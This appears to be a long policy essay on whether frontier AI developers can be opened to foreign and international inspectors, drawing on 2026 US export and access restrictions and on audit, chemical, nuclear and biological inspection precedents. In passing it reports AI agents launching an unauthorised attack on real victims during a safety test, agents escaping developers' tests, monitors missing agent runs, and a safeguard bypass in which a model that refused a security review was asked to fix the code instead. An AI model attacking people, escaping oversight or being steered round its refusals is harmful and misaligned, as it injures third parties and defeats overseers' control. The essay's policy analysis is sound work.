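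China can rely on its data laws. A company that breaks Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which restricts handing data to foreign authorities, can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000). In serious cases it can also lose its business licence, which would worry a large developer far more than the fine. Chinese secrecy law makes the risk hard to judge, because a company may not know whether a document contains state secrets until an official decides.

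Democracies have similar laws. A French statute of 1968 makes it a crime to give foreign authorities commercial or technical information for use as evidence, except through treaty channels. It could affect an inspection of Mistral. Both the French and the Chinese rules allow for international agreements, so either country could let treaty inspectors into its companies without repealing its rules.

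### Pressure without an order

A government that is also an important customer may not need to use these laws. On 5 June, a national-security directive required US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House. Earlier in the year, the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first American company to be given that label. Neither measure concerned foreign testers. But a company with such a label has little leverage to refuse the government's next demand, as RUSI argues, and other developers can see what happened to Anthropic.

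The government can also ask a developer to restrict access to a model. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, although Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

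By July, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly needed government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their most capable cybersecurity models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeats a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and called participation voluntary. Both accounts may be accurate, because after the June export order, a company may treat a voluntary request as compulsory.

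A government's informal request to a developer would often be harder for an inspectorate to deal with than a formal order. An order has a date and a legal basis, and the developer can apply for a licence or try to challenge it. If the developer follows a request, the decision is officially its own, so the government has no order to defend and the inspectorate may never learn that the request was made.

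### June: Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In early June, American policy seemed to leave room for foreign access. The president's order of 2 June called for voluntary pre-release reviews, which officials had reportedly shortened from 90 days to 30. On the same day, Anthropic announced that it would give more organisations access to Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities. It also offered the EU access after weeks of negotiations. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, to the public.

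Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The published wording mentions no exception for permanent residents or allies. The EU lost the access it had been offered days before.

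Anthropic then disabled both models for all its customers because it was unsure of its users' nationalities and could not otherwise comply safely. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also stopped American hospitals and banks from using the models, which may help explain why it didn't last.

The government was worried about the reported method of bypassing the models' safeguards. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, Anthropic had already shown the research behind the claim to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. The researchers had given the models code containing known flaws and others they had planted, and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused, so they asked the models to fix the code instead. Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read the paper, joined other security specialists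 in calling for an end to the controls.

Her account is useful, but she read the paper at Anthropic's request, before the order, and the government may have had information that she lacked. Independent testers could have helped to settle the dispute, but foreign testers could not, because the order had taken away their access to the models they needed to test.

European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in mid-June. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive, though the governments did discuss a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models. On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, but only to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the export order on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which foreign organisations could have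 Mythos.

The effects on foreign regulators lasted longer. Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, reports that delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for relevant information from the US government before it took similar action again. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, worried that tighter American and Chinese controls could put other countries at a strategic disadvantage. The delegates' request was modest, since a warning would not have let them test anything.

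### September and October: AISI and the unreleased models

AISI had better access to American models than any other foreign government body. In April it was the only one to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI has about 100 staff and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million this year, so the US government was restricting an agency that had more money for this work than its own.

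Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the *Financial Times*' finding that this was the first major model AISI had not received before launch. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got only the older Mythos 5.

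Anthropic did not explain its decision, but its launch announcement said it was coordinating with the US government on access for more domestic and international partners. The British government played the matter down. In IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

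A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior American official said that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that Washington was doing this "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

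Trump had met Prime Minister Andy Burnham in New York two days before the report appeared. Burnham used his trip to the UN to propose a leading role for AISI in AI safety, but his officials confirmed that the institute might have to wait for American permission.

News organisations disagree about how binding the measure was. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story, describes an instruction in its headline but a request from his administration in its text. A later Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit describes a policy that required White House approval. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls the measure both a ban and something Washington asked for. No published order has come to light, so "request" is the safer word. After June, though, the companies knew that the government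 could turn a request into an order within hours.

It is also unclear when the policy began. The American official said it had applied to every new frontier model, whereas Bloomberg called it a change. If it was already in force in August, the government may have finished with GPT-6 Astra in time for AISI to test the model before release. The government may also have applied the policy to only some models.

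Reports also differ on how much access AISI lost. The summary above *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) mentions a second model that Anthropic had declined to submit within a month, but the other accounts identify only Mythos 5.1. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request so far. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

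The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. A Reuters summary of the story, published by CNA, said American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The White House and both companies did not immediately comment.

The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, spoke about it the next day at Imperial College London. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the government's text of his speech, in which he said Britain had worked with the US government and the laboratories to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The work included meetings at the UN and at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles had hosted leading AI developers. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the result.

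"Retain" suggests that Britain never lost its access, while the newspapers described a reversal. Both could be accurate if AISI had lacked access to one model and the government had feared losing access to the rest. Narayan said AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon", but that is a Google model, and the September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

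By 17 November, AISI had listed a study of GPT-6 Astra and one of an incident involving Mythos 5, but none of Mythos 5.1. It may have tested Mythos 5.1 without publishing anything.

Narayan acknowledged that the agreement might not last. He told reporters that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But he was confident that AISI would be able to test the current generation of models. Neither government has published terms that would require the US to let AISI test the next generation.

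### The instruction to CAISI

A home state that blocks no foreign inspectors can still keep other countries uninformed by withholding its own results. The US government reportedly told CAISI in 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. This matters because countries without an institute of their own depend on what the American and British institutes publish, and most plans for state-mediated inspection assume that the home state will share what it finds.

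The halt seems to have been partial. In late July, after the reported instruction, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that the model trailed the leading American models in hacking ability. The government may have made an exception for foreign models, or for joint work that a partner publishes. Either exception would give outsiders more official American information about Chinese models than about American ones. An international body that depended on CAISI for its evidence would have the same problem.

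### China and the American audit inspectors

The longest comparable dispute is over accounting. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC, the federal securities regulator. The Act also applies to foreign audit firms, so a Shanghai firm that audits a Chinese company listed in New York must register with the PCAOB and let it examine the audit files.

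Dozens of Chinese firms registered, but their government would not let the inspectors in. It regarded an inspection by American officials on Chinese soil as a violation of its sovereignty, and it argued that audit files could contain state secrets, such as a bank's loans to arms factories. Rules issued in 2009 required the files to stay in China and required Chinese regulators to carry out most of any on-site inspection.

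Audit firms in China have faced conflicting demands from the Chinese and American governments. In 2011 the SEC demanded files from Deloitte's Shanghai firm, which had audited Longtop, a Chinese software company suspected of fraud. The firm refused, saying that its partners could go to prison in China if it complied. The SEC then brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks. In January 2014 an SEC judge barred the affiliates from auditing American-listed companies for six months, but the ban never took effect. The affiliates settled a year later for $500,000 each, after the SEC had begun to receive files through the Chinese regulator.

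In 2013 the two countries agreed to share documents in investigations of suspected misconduct, but the agreement did not cover routine inspections, which look for poor audits before anyone suspects fraud. American investors kept buying shares in companies whose auditors the PCAOB had not inspected. The United States could have cancelled the audit firms' registration at any time, but that would have left hundreds of companies without an acceptable auditor and hurt American shareholders.

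In April 2020 the coffee chain Luckin, which was listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which the president signed that December. It required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally declared that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. About 250 Chinese companies were then at risk of losing their American listings.

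China changed its position within months. In April 2022 its securities regulator proposed dropping the rule that Chinese officials must carry out most of an inspection. On 26 August China signed a protocol with the PCAOB that let the US regulator choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete files without deletions, and interview any staff involved. Inspectors could view some personal data only on site, but could keep copies of other information they needed.

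Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. China did not say that the inspections were the reason. Still, the companies whose files were most likely to contain government secrets were already leaving the exchange before the inspectors arrived. A state that agreed to AI inspections could similarly move its most sensitive projects into a military laboratory that the agreement didn't cover.

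More than 30 PCAOB staff carried out the first inspections over nine weeks, from September to November 2022. They worked in Hong Kong, even when examining a mainland firm. In December the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was blocking inspections. Later that month, Congress cut the period of obstruction that triggers a trading ban from three years to two.

The PCAOB's inspections found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it reviewed, four by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. The deficiencies meant that the auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions, not necessarily that the companies' accounts were wrong. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms and some of their staff a total of $7.9 million, in cases that included widespread cheating on internal training tests at PwC.

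The PCAOB continued its inspections in the following years and had not renewed its finding against China by late 2025. China could still withdraw its cooperation, but Chinese companies would risk a trading ban after two years. The PCAOB also faces opposition in the United States, where the House of Representatives voted in 2025 to close it and move its work to the SEC, but the Senate's budget rules blocked the provision.

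### Why governments want to keep inspectors out

Governments can use national security as an excuse, but some of their fears about AI inspections are well founded. Training methods or model weights could leak through inspectors, and American officials mainly fear that they would reach China. Chinese officials have the same reason to distrust an inspectorate with American staff.

A model that can attack computer systems is dangerous even when the tester is honest. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 agents carried out an unauthorised attack on real people and organisations through software the victims relied on. AISI disclosed the incident itself, and on 1 October it described changes to its security and the work that remained. An American official who wanted to limit foreign testing could cite this case, though OpenAI and Anthropic had also let agents escape from their own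 tests.

AISI recruits some of its staff from British intelligence agencies and works with those agencies to identify threats. The United States may not mind these ties, since it shares more secrets with Britain than with almost any other country. It would be more concerned about a tester with similar ties to a government it trusted less, because that government could use a list of the weaknesses a model can exploit to choose targets.

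The official explanation for the September request was that US systems should be secured first, which is a reasonable ground for a short delay. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, its home state will want time to repair them before more people can use the model. But foreign governments run much of the same software and need that time too. Narayan said that the British government's monitoring service had cut the average time for fixing a known weakness from 50 days to eight, but those eight days begin only when somebody tells the government about it.

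The value of secrecy depends partly on how soon competitors catch up. In mid-2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A head start of a few weeks is useful when the gap is a matter of months, but permanently excluding foreign testers would protect a hacking ability that may soon be public anyway. The case for secrecy is stronger for training methods, which competitors can't learn just by using the model.

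Chatham House argues that restrictions on allies and foreign safety institutes don't prepare the United States for a global crisis caused by AI, and weaken the shared evidence it would need during one. It also doubts that controls can fully stop models or chips from spreading. Leicht's *Locked Down* is more sympathetic to the governments. Leicht expects states to take control of frontier AI because the security risks are real, and wants security measures that distribute some of the resulting power instead of concentrating all of it in intelligence agencies. Outside inspection could be one such measure if the inspectors were secure enough for the state to tolerate them.

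The measures of 2026 did not distinguish between kinds of access. The June order treated a British tester sending questions to a model the same as someone trying to steal its weights. A more careful rule could let foreign inspectors test a model's behaviour on the developer's computers, require a licence to see internal records, and keep the weights and training methods closed. Many inspections could go ahead on those terms, but an inspection to find out whether a developer had trained its model to deceive people would achieve little without access to the weights and training methods.

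### Why an international body might fare differently

AISI and the PCAOB are both national bodies. AISI depends on the companies' consent and had no legal recourse when the White House intervened. It regained its position through the British government, which is allied with Washington and whose ministers can call their American counterparts. An international organisation would have to rely on its members to do this, and some might be glad to see a rival's inspection fail.

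The PCAOB had legal power over the audit firms, but it was of little use until Congress threatened to close the American stock market to the firms' clients. An international body has no stock market, though its members could close their own markets to an uninspected developer. As with trade sanctions against uncertified states, those members would then lose access to some of the best models.

In both disputes, the inspectors also worked for a single foreign government. China had to let officials of its main rival read its companies' files, and the United States had to decide whether one foreign government could test American models before anyone else. A state may find it easier to admit an international body that it helped create, whose rules also apply to its rivals and whose reports don't go to a single foreign government. But it may also find an international team harder to admit, because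 a team from twelve countries gives twelve intelligence services a chance to place someone on it. Neither dispute shows which consideration would prevail, since nobody has asked the United States or China to admit international inspectors to an AI laboratory under a treaty.

Audit files are also easier to protect than AI models. The PCAOB wanted to know whether an auditor had checked a company's accounts. Any state secrets in the files were incidental to that question, so limits on viewing sensitive data hardly hindered its inspections. Similarly, an AI inspector investigating an agent's escape can usually learn what happened from the logs, without access to the model's weights. But an inspector who wants to know how a model acquired a dangerous ability may need to see exactly what the state is trying to hide.

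A treaty could at least change what happens after a refusal. In September, the US government did not have to tell AISI which models it was withholding, for how long, or why. A treaty could require the home state to put each objection in writing within a few days, limit it to particular records or rooms, and offer the inspectors another way to answer their question. The state could still refuse, but the inspectors could report the refusal, and other governments would know which of the developer's claims nobody had been allowed to check.

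## Terms on which states have admitted foreign inspectors to private plants

The United States and China both admit foreign inspectors to private chemical plants, although these plants have trade secrets and both governments worry about spies. The United States has also accepted inspections at some civil nuclear sites, but in 2001 it rejected a treaty that would have opened its biological sites. These three cases give a fairly good idea of what a powerful state wants in return for opening its companies to foreigners.

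### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make plastics, pesticides and medicines, so the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks private plants as well as military sites.

Companies report to their own government first. In Britain, about 350 organisations a year send data to a government office, which passes declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The OPCW then chooses plants to inspect and notifies the government, which tells the company. British law requires companies to let the inspectors in.

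In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Only 11 were at sites declared for the most dangerous category of chemicals, which includes nerve agents. Another 130 were at plants that make ordinary organic chemicals but might be able to switch to more dangerous ones.

The treaty gives inspectors 24 hours at an ordinary plant, after five days' notice. Each year, a country can receive at most three inspections plus 5% of the number of plants it has declared, and never more than 20. This limit covers ordinary plants and those that make the least restricted of the listed chemicals. Britain declared 66 plants in 2025, so it could have received about six inspections, but it received three.

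Inspectors check whether a plant's activities match its declaration and whether it has any chemicals it shouldn't have. When they analyse a sample, they can set their software to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, which keeps the company's other ingredients secret even from the person running the test.

Congress set the US terms in a 1998 act, reproduced in FAS's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation*. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, but officials from the environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not attend, so a company has less reason to fear that a weapons inspection will lead to a fine for an environmental or safety violation. The president can reject individual inspectors, and no court can review that decision.

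The owner of a plant can refuse entry without giving a reason. The government may then ask a judge for a warrant, and the State Department can fine the company up to $25,000 a day if it still resists. Inspectors can't look at research, pricing, sales or personnel data unless the treaty requires it, and they can't send samples abroad for analysis.

U.S. law still lets the president refuse any inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention if he decides it may threaten national security. The treaty itself gives members no such general right. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the treaty's supporters feared that other countries would copy the U.S. provision and weaken the treaty. No president is publicly known to have used the provision.

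Supporters worried mainly about the provision's effect on challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member state, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. If the owner of an American site refuses entry, US officials must show a judge probable cause to get a criminal search warrant, and a foreign government's suspicions may not be enough.

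The state under challenge can't keep the inspectors out altogether, but the treaty lets it limit their work through managed access. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to chemicals relevant to the treaty. It can also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they pick at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way.

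These rules remain untested. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state had requested a challenge inspection since 1997, and no later request has become public. A request amounts to a formal accusation, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused can claim innocence. States have preferred to invite the OPCW to help on their own territory, as Ukraine has done three times. The OPCW's staff can't make up for the lack of requests. In March 2026 its director-general told members that the staff had no authority to investigate alleged chemical attacks in Sudan on their own initiative.

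An AI inspectorate should be able to start an inspection without one government accusing another. A serious incident, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computer systems, could trigger an inspection automatically. The inspected state would then have less reason to take the visit as an insult.

Governments can also weaken an inspectorate by not paying for it. The OPCW had planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 but warned in March that it might not complete them all, because of insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in several countries. By November it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, mainly because of unpaid American contributions, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). An outside expert said the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million share by October. The OPCW plans to pause operational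 activities in December.

### Civil nuclear sites in the United States

As a nuclear-armed state, the United States is exempt from mandatory IAEA inspections, but in 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear sites to inspectors. He was responding to complaints from West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries that only their companies would bear the cost of inspections and the risk of espionage.

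The United States' safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force in December 1980, according to the State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. The U.S. government gives the IAEA a list of eligible sites, leaving out those that matter directly to national security. The agency chooses which ones to inspect, and has usually chosen only a few. The United States may legally make nuclear weapons, so the IAEA has little reason to spend its budget checking whether American power stations are diverting uranium.

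Inspecting only declared sites can leave secret work undetected. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that annual visits to declared sites had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. In 1997 the IAEA's members adopted a model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and some access to undeclared places.

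The American version came into force in 2009. NRC's *Additional Protocol*, an explanation by the US nuclear regulator, describes the American text as nearly identical to the model apart from a national-security exclusion. This exclusion covers activities "with direct national security significance to the United States" and any associated locations or information. The United States also decides when and where to use managed access to protect such activities, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). The other four nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China, have their own altered versions.

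A section of the U.S. Code on inspections requires American officials to accompany IAEA inspectors at all times and excludes nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. It also requires a review of spying risks at least every five years. Nothing in the law allows anyone to give the IAEA classified information, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*.

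In findings included in the U.S. Code, Congress gave two reasons for accepting inspections that no treaty required: voluntary American participation demonstrates commitment to the system, and the United States benefits when more countries sign Additional Protocols. The exclusion protected the sites the United States cared about most, so it gave up little in return for better inspections elsewhere.

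In 2026 the United States accepted weaker terms for Saudi Arabia, a country it wants to supply. Their planned nuclear agreement doesn't require an Additional Protocol. The Straits Times reports in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* that the accompanying inspection text gives the IAEA access to any place on a declared site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there. The model protocol has much the same notice periods but also gives access to undeclared places, and the need for that access was the main lesson from Iraq.

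The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, called the terms "very satisfactory" on 18 November, when American lawmakers had yet to approve the nuclear agreement. He was also running for UN secretary-general and needed Washington not to oppose him.

An AI treaty with the same limit would let inspectors search a declared data centre within hours but never visit an undeclared one. That would be enough to investigate an incident at a known developer but not to enforce a ban on large training runs, because a developer that wanted to cheat would train at an undeclared site.

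### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectorate. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have created one to visit declared sites regularly and investigate suspected violations.

Some governments held trial inspections to test whether a plant could satisfy inspectors without revealing its secrets. British officials rehearsed visits at several sites in the 1990s, including a pharmaceutical pilot plant, and reported that managed access could protect commercial information. But the plants' own government ran these rehearsals, so they can't show how well managed access would work with inspectors from a rival country.

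American drug companies continued to oppose routine visits. Their trade association, PhRMA, would accept only investigations based on specific evidence. A company may spend years developing a microorganism or a production process, and a competitor might learn a great deal from a small sample or a look at the equipment.

The chemical industry had been much more helpful than the drug industry. Its companies advised on the chemical treaty for years and hosted trial inspections. They also expected to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade with non-members. Their association put the possible loss at about $600 million a year. Drug companies faced no comparable loss, so consulting them early didn't win their support.

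The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol on 25 July 2001. Mahley, the head of the American delegation, argued in his speech, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), that inspections wouldn't work. He said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, many of which changed often. Weapons chemicals are made in a limited number of recognisable plants, but almost any sizeable biological facility could in principle be put to hostile use. He concluded that inspectors would visit a nearly random selection of sites, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.

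Donald Mahley also argued that the visits would expose secrets. A competitor could infer from a plant's capacity how large a market its owner expected, and might even learn from the layout why the plant was efficient. A company that covered its equipment might look guilty and have to reveal more to clear its name. The United States also had the largest declared biodefence programme, so it believed it had the most to lose.

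He concluded that no version of the protocol could have a "utility" that "outweighs its risk". He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible wouldn't have produced useful, accurate or complete information. The United States had accepted some risk to trade secrets in the chemical treaty, so these doubts probably mattered as much as the risk to secrets.

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the US decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. They were partly right, because inspections can deter some cheating without finding all of it. But other governments decided not to finish the protocol without the United States, as Rissanen (2001) reported two weeks later in *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward*.

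The talks might have failed anyway. One delegation wanted the treaty's members to give up their separate export controls, which the United States refused to do. The same week, a delegation asked to remove all references to trade secrets from the text because only "a few advanced countries" cared about them. Negotiations over frontier AI would probably cause the same argument, since most countries have no developer whose secrets they need to protect.

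### How direct the inspections were

In all of these cases, a government receives the inspectors' request, escorts them and answers for the result, so none of them is direct inspection. A plant owner in the United States can help prepare the agreement that sets out what inspectors may see, but the parties to it are the government and the OPCW.

Of the four tests of directness, the chemical treaty does best on findings, because they go to the OPCW as well as the home state. The home state grants entry and punishes companies that resist, and the United States also keeps a veto. The main example of a more direct system remains Euratom, whose inspectors can get an order from a European court.

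When inspectors go through a government to reach a private plant, the government can get a warrant, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) cannot do by itself. But if the government and the company are hiding something together, the inspectors have to ask one of them for help against the other.

### The same terms at a frontier developer

In these cases, states repeatedly sought a government escort for inspectors, an inspection limited to a narrow question, a right to refuse, reciprocity, and a chance for industry to help write the rules. These terms improve the odds of agreement but don't guarantee it, since the biological protocol failed even though its drafters had tried to provide most of them.

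A government escort would reassure a state that feared foreign inspectors were spying on its developers. It would also make Larkfield's engineers more guarded in interviews, particularly if Larkfield sold models to the same government, so the escort should stay outside the room for some of them. The American rule that keeps other regulators away is worth copying. Developers face lawsuits over the books and pictures in their training data, and they would show inspectors that data more willingly if nobody could use the inspection as evidence of copyright infringement.

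Limiting inspectors to a narrow question protects unrelated secrets, but they may miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. At Larkfield, the inspectors asked whether the monitor covered every agent, and found runs that it had missed. If they had asked only whether the monitored agents behaved well, they would have read 412 logs and probably found no problem.

The right to refuse protects military work. At a nuclear site, that work often has its own building or fence, but military and civilian customers can share an AI model. An exclusion for all information "associated with" national security could therefore cover nearly everything inspectors need. The government could instead follow the nuclear practice of listing eligible sites in advance. It would name the computing clusters and projects that are off limits to inspectors, and everything else would be open. Other states would then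 know roughly how much they couldn't see.

Reciprocity addresses the fear that only rivals will benefit, but it can also lead to inspections in the wrong places. The OPCW, for example, must consider geographical balance when it selects ordinary chemical plants to inspect. There are few frontier AI developers, and most are in two countries, so an AI inspection body would waste many of its visits if it tried to spread them evenly across countries. It would do better to apply the same rules to every developer.

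States and developers could each object to particular inspectors, as the United States can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the United States excluded Chinese nationals and China excluded Americans, each inspection would lose many of the people best able to understand a frontier model. Other countries have experts too, but an inspection body would need to recruit and train them long before the first incident.

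Consulting developers early would help inspectors learn which records exist and which ones companies most want to protect. But developers would also ask for permanent exemptions. For example, an agreement in 2027 might put training methods off limits, and an accident in 2029 might turn out to have been caused by those methods. The agreement should therefore come up for review after every serious incident.

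The American chemical law also lets a company claim compensation from the US government for leaked trade secrets. Larkfield, whose expected loss from leaks was $80 million a year, would have less reason to resist inspection if its government promised to compensate it. But the government would then carry the risk and might resist inspection on Larkfield's behalf.

Leaks would also be hard to prove. Under the statute, courts must consider, among other things, whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. In AI, rivals often develop similar methods within months without any leak, so a court might compensate a company for ordinary competition or refuse to compensate it for a real theft.

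### When the evidence is the secret

The main objection to applying these precedents to AI is that chemical and nuclear inspectors look for a substance. They can test for a nerve agent or measure uranium without learning how the owner runs its business. AI inspectors have no such substance to test for, and the evidence they need may be what a developer most wants to hide. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a state log off its computers during a challenge inspection, which would leave inspectors at an AI laboratory with little to examine.

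Inspecting an AI developer differs less from inspecting a chemical plant than it seems. Chemical inspectors also come across secrets, which is why the United States won't let their samples leave the country. AI inspectors could investigate incidents like the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins mainly from logs, without learning how the developer trained its model.

Uranium enrichment offers a closer comparison. The design of the centrifuges that enrich uranium is both a commercial secret and a weapons secret. In the early 1980s, a group of countries with the technology worked out rules with the IAEA and Euratom for inspecting enrichment plants. Inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times a year. They check the pipework and measure how enriched the uranium is, but don't examine the inside of the centrifuges.

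Testing a model's answers without seeing how its developer trained it follows the same idea, but reveals much less. If the uranium in the pipes is enriched only to the level used in power stations, the plant isn't making bomb material at that point. The 600 failed test attacks on the hospital's network gave no such assurance about how Larkfield's model would behave outside the test.

No form of managed access fully protects a developer's confidential information when inspectors need the weights and training records themselves. Technical measures can reduce how much inspectors take away, but the people who interpret the evidence still have to understand it.

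Frontier AI therefore falls between the chemical and biological industries. Its developers are few and easy to name, so Mahley's objection about tens of thousands of sites doesn't apply for now. Most of the risk is also at the companies that inspectors would visit first. But its secrets, like a drug company's, include valuable ideas that inspectors can remember after they leave. States would agree most easily to a treaty that first covered incidents, computing power and monitoring, and added training methods only after inspectors had shown that they could keep secrets.

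### What a state gets in return

A state has good reason to admit inspectors when

value of what it learns about rivals > expected loss from opening its own developers.

Suppose a treaty would subject five American developers and three Chinese ones to one inspection each. Every government expects to lose 10 points when inspectors visit one of its own developers and to gain 12 when they visit a foreign one. These numbers are invented, and every developer counts equally. The United States would gain 36 points (3 × 12) and lose 50 (5 × 10), so it would refuse. China would gain 60 and lose 30. A state without a developer would gain 96 and lose nothing.

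Managed access reduces both what a state risks revealing and what it can learn, because the same rules protect its own secrets and its rivals'. The table shows each state's net result under three sets of rules.

| Rules | United States | China | State with no developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access: lose 10, gain 12 | −14 | +30 | +96 |
| Broad secrecy: lose 6, gain 8 | −6 | +22 | +64 |
| Precise questions: lose 4, gain 10 | +10 | +38 | +80 |

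Broad secrecy reduces the American loss but doesn't make the treaty worthwhile, because the United States also learns less about China. The third set of rules works because it protects secrets that inspectors don't need and still gives them most of the answers they do need. Negotiators should therefore consider how much evidence each restriction would keep from inspectors as well as how much it would protect.

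What a state gains from inspections also depends on what the states have promised each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, so its members benefit when inspectors find that a rival has none. If the United States and China hadn't agreed to any limit on AI, they could learn about each other from inspections, but not whether either was keeping its word. Inspections are worth more alongside a rule, such as a ban on unmonitored agents or a limit on training.

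The United States has the most secrets to lose, but inspections in China could be worth more to it than the example assumes. American officials can download and test many Chinese models, but they can't easily find out how much computing power a Chinese laboratory has or whether it works for the army. A reliable answer to either question might justify accepting several inspections in California.

China has fewer leading developers to expose and might learn more from American ones, so a simple calculation suggests it should take part. But it already learns a good deal from American company reports, court cases and newspapers. It might also see much greater harm in letting foreigners question its engineers or discover links between its companies and the state. If China expected to lose 25 points per developer under full access, it too would refuse, since it would gain 60 points and lose 75.

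China has accepted chemical inspections under a treaty that also obliges Japan to destroy the large numbers of chemical weapons it left on Chinese territory after the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far, or about 86%. An AI agreement might likewise need to give China something besides information, such as access to chips or a say in the standards.

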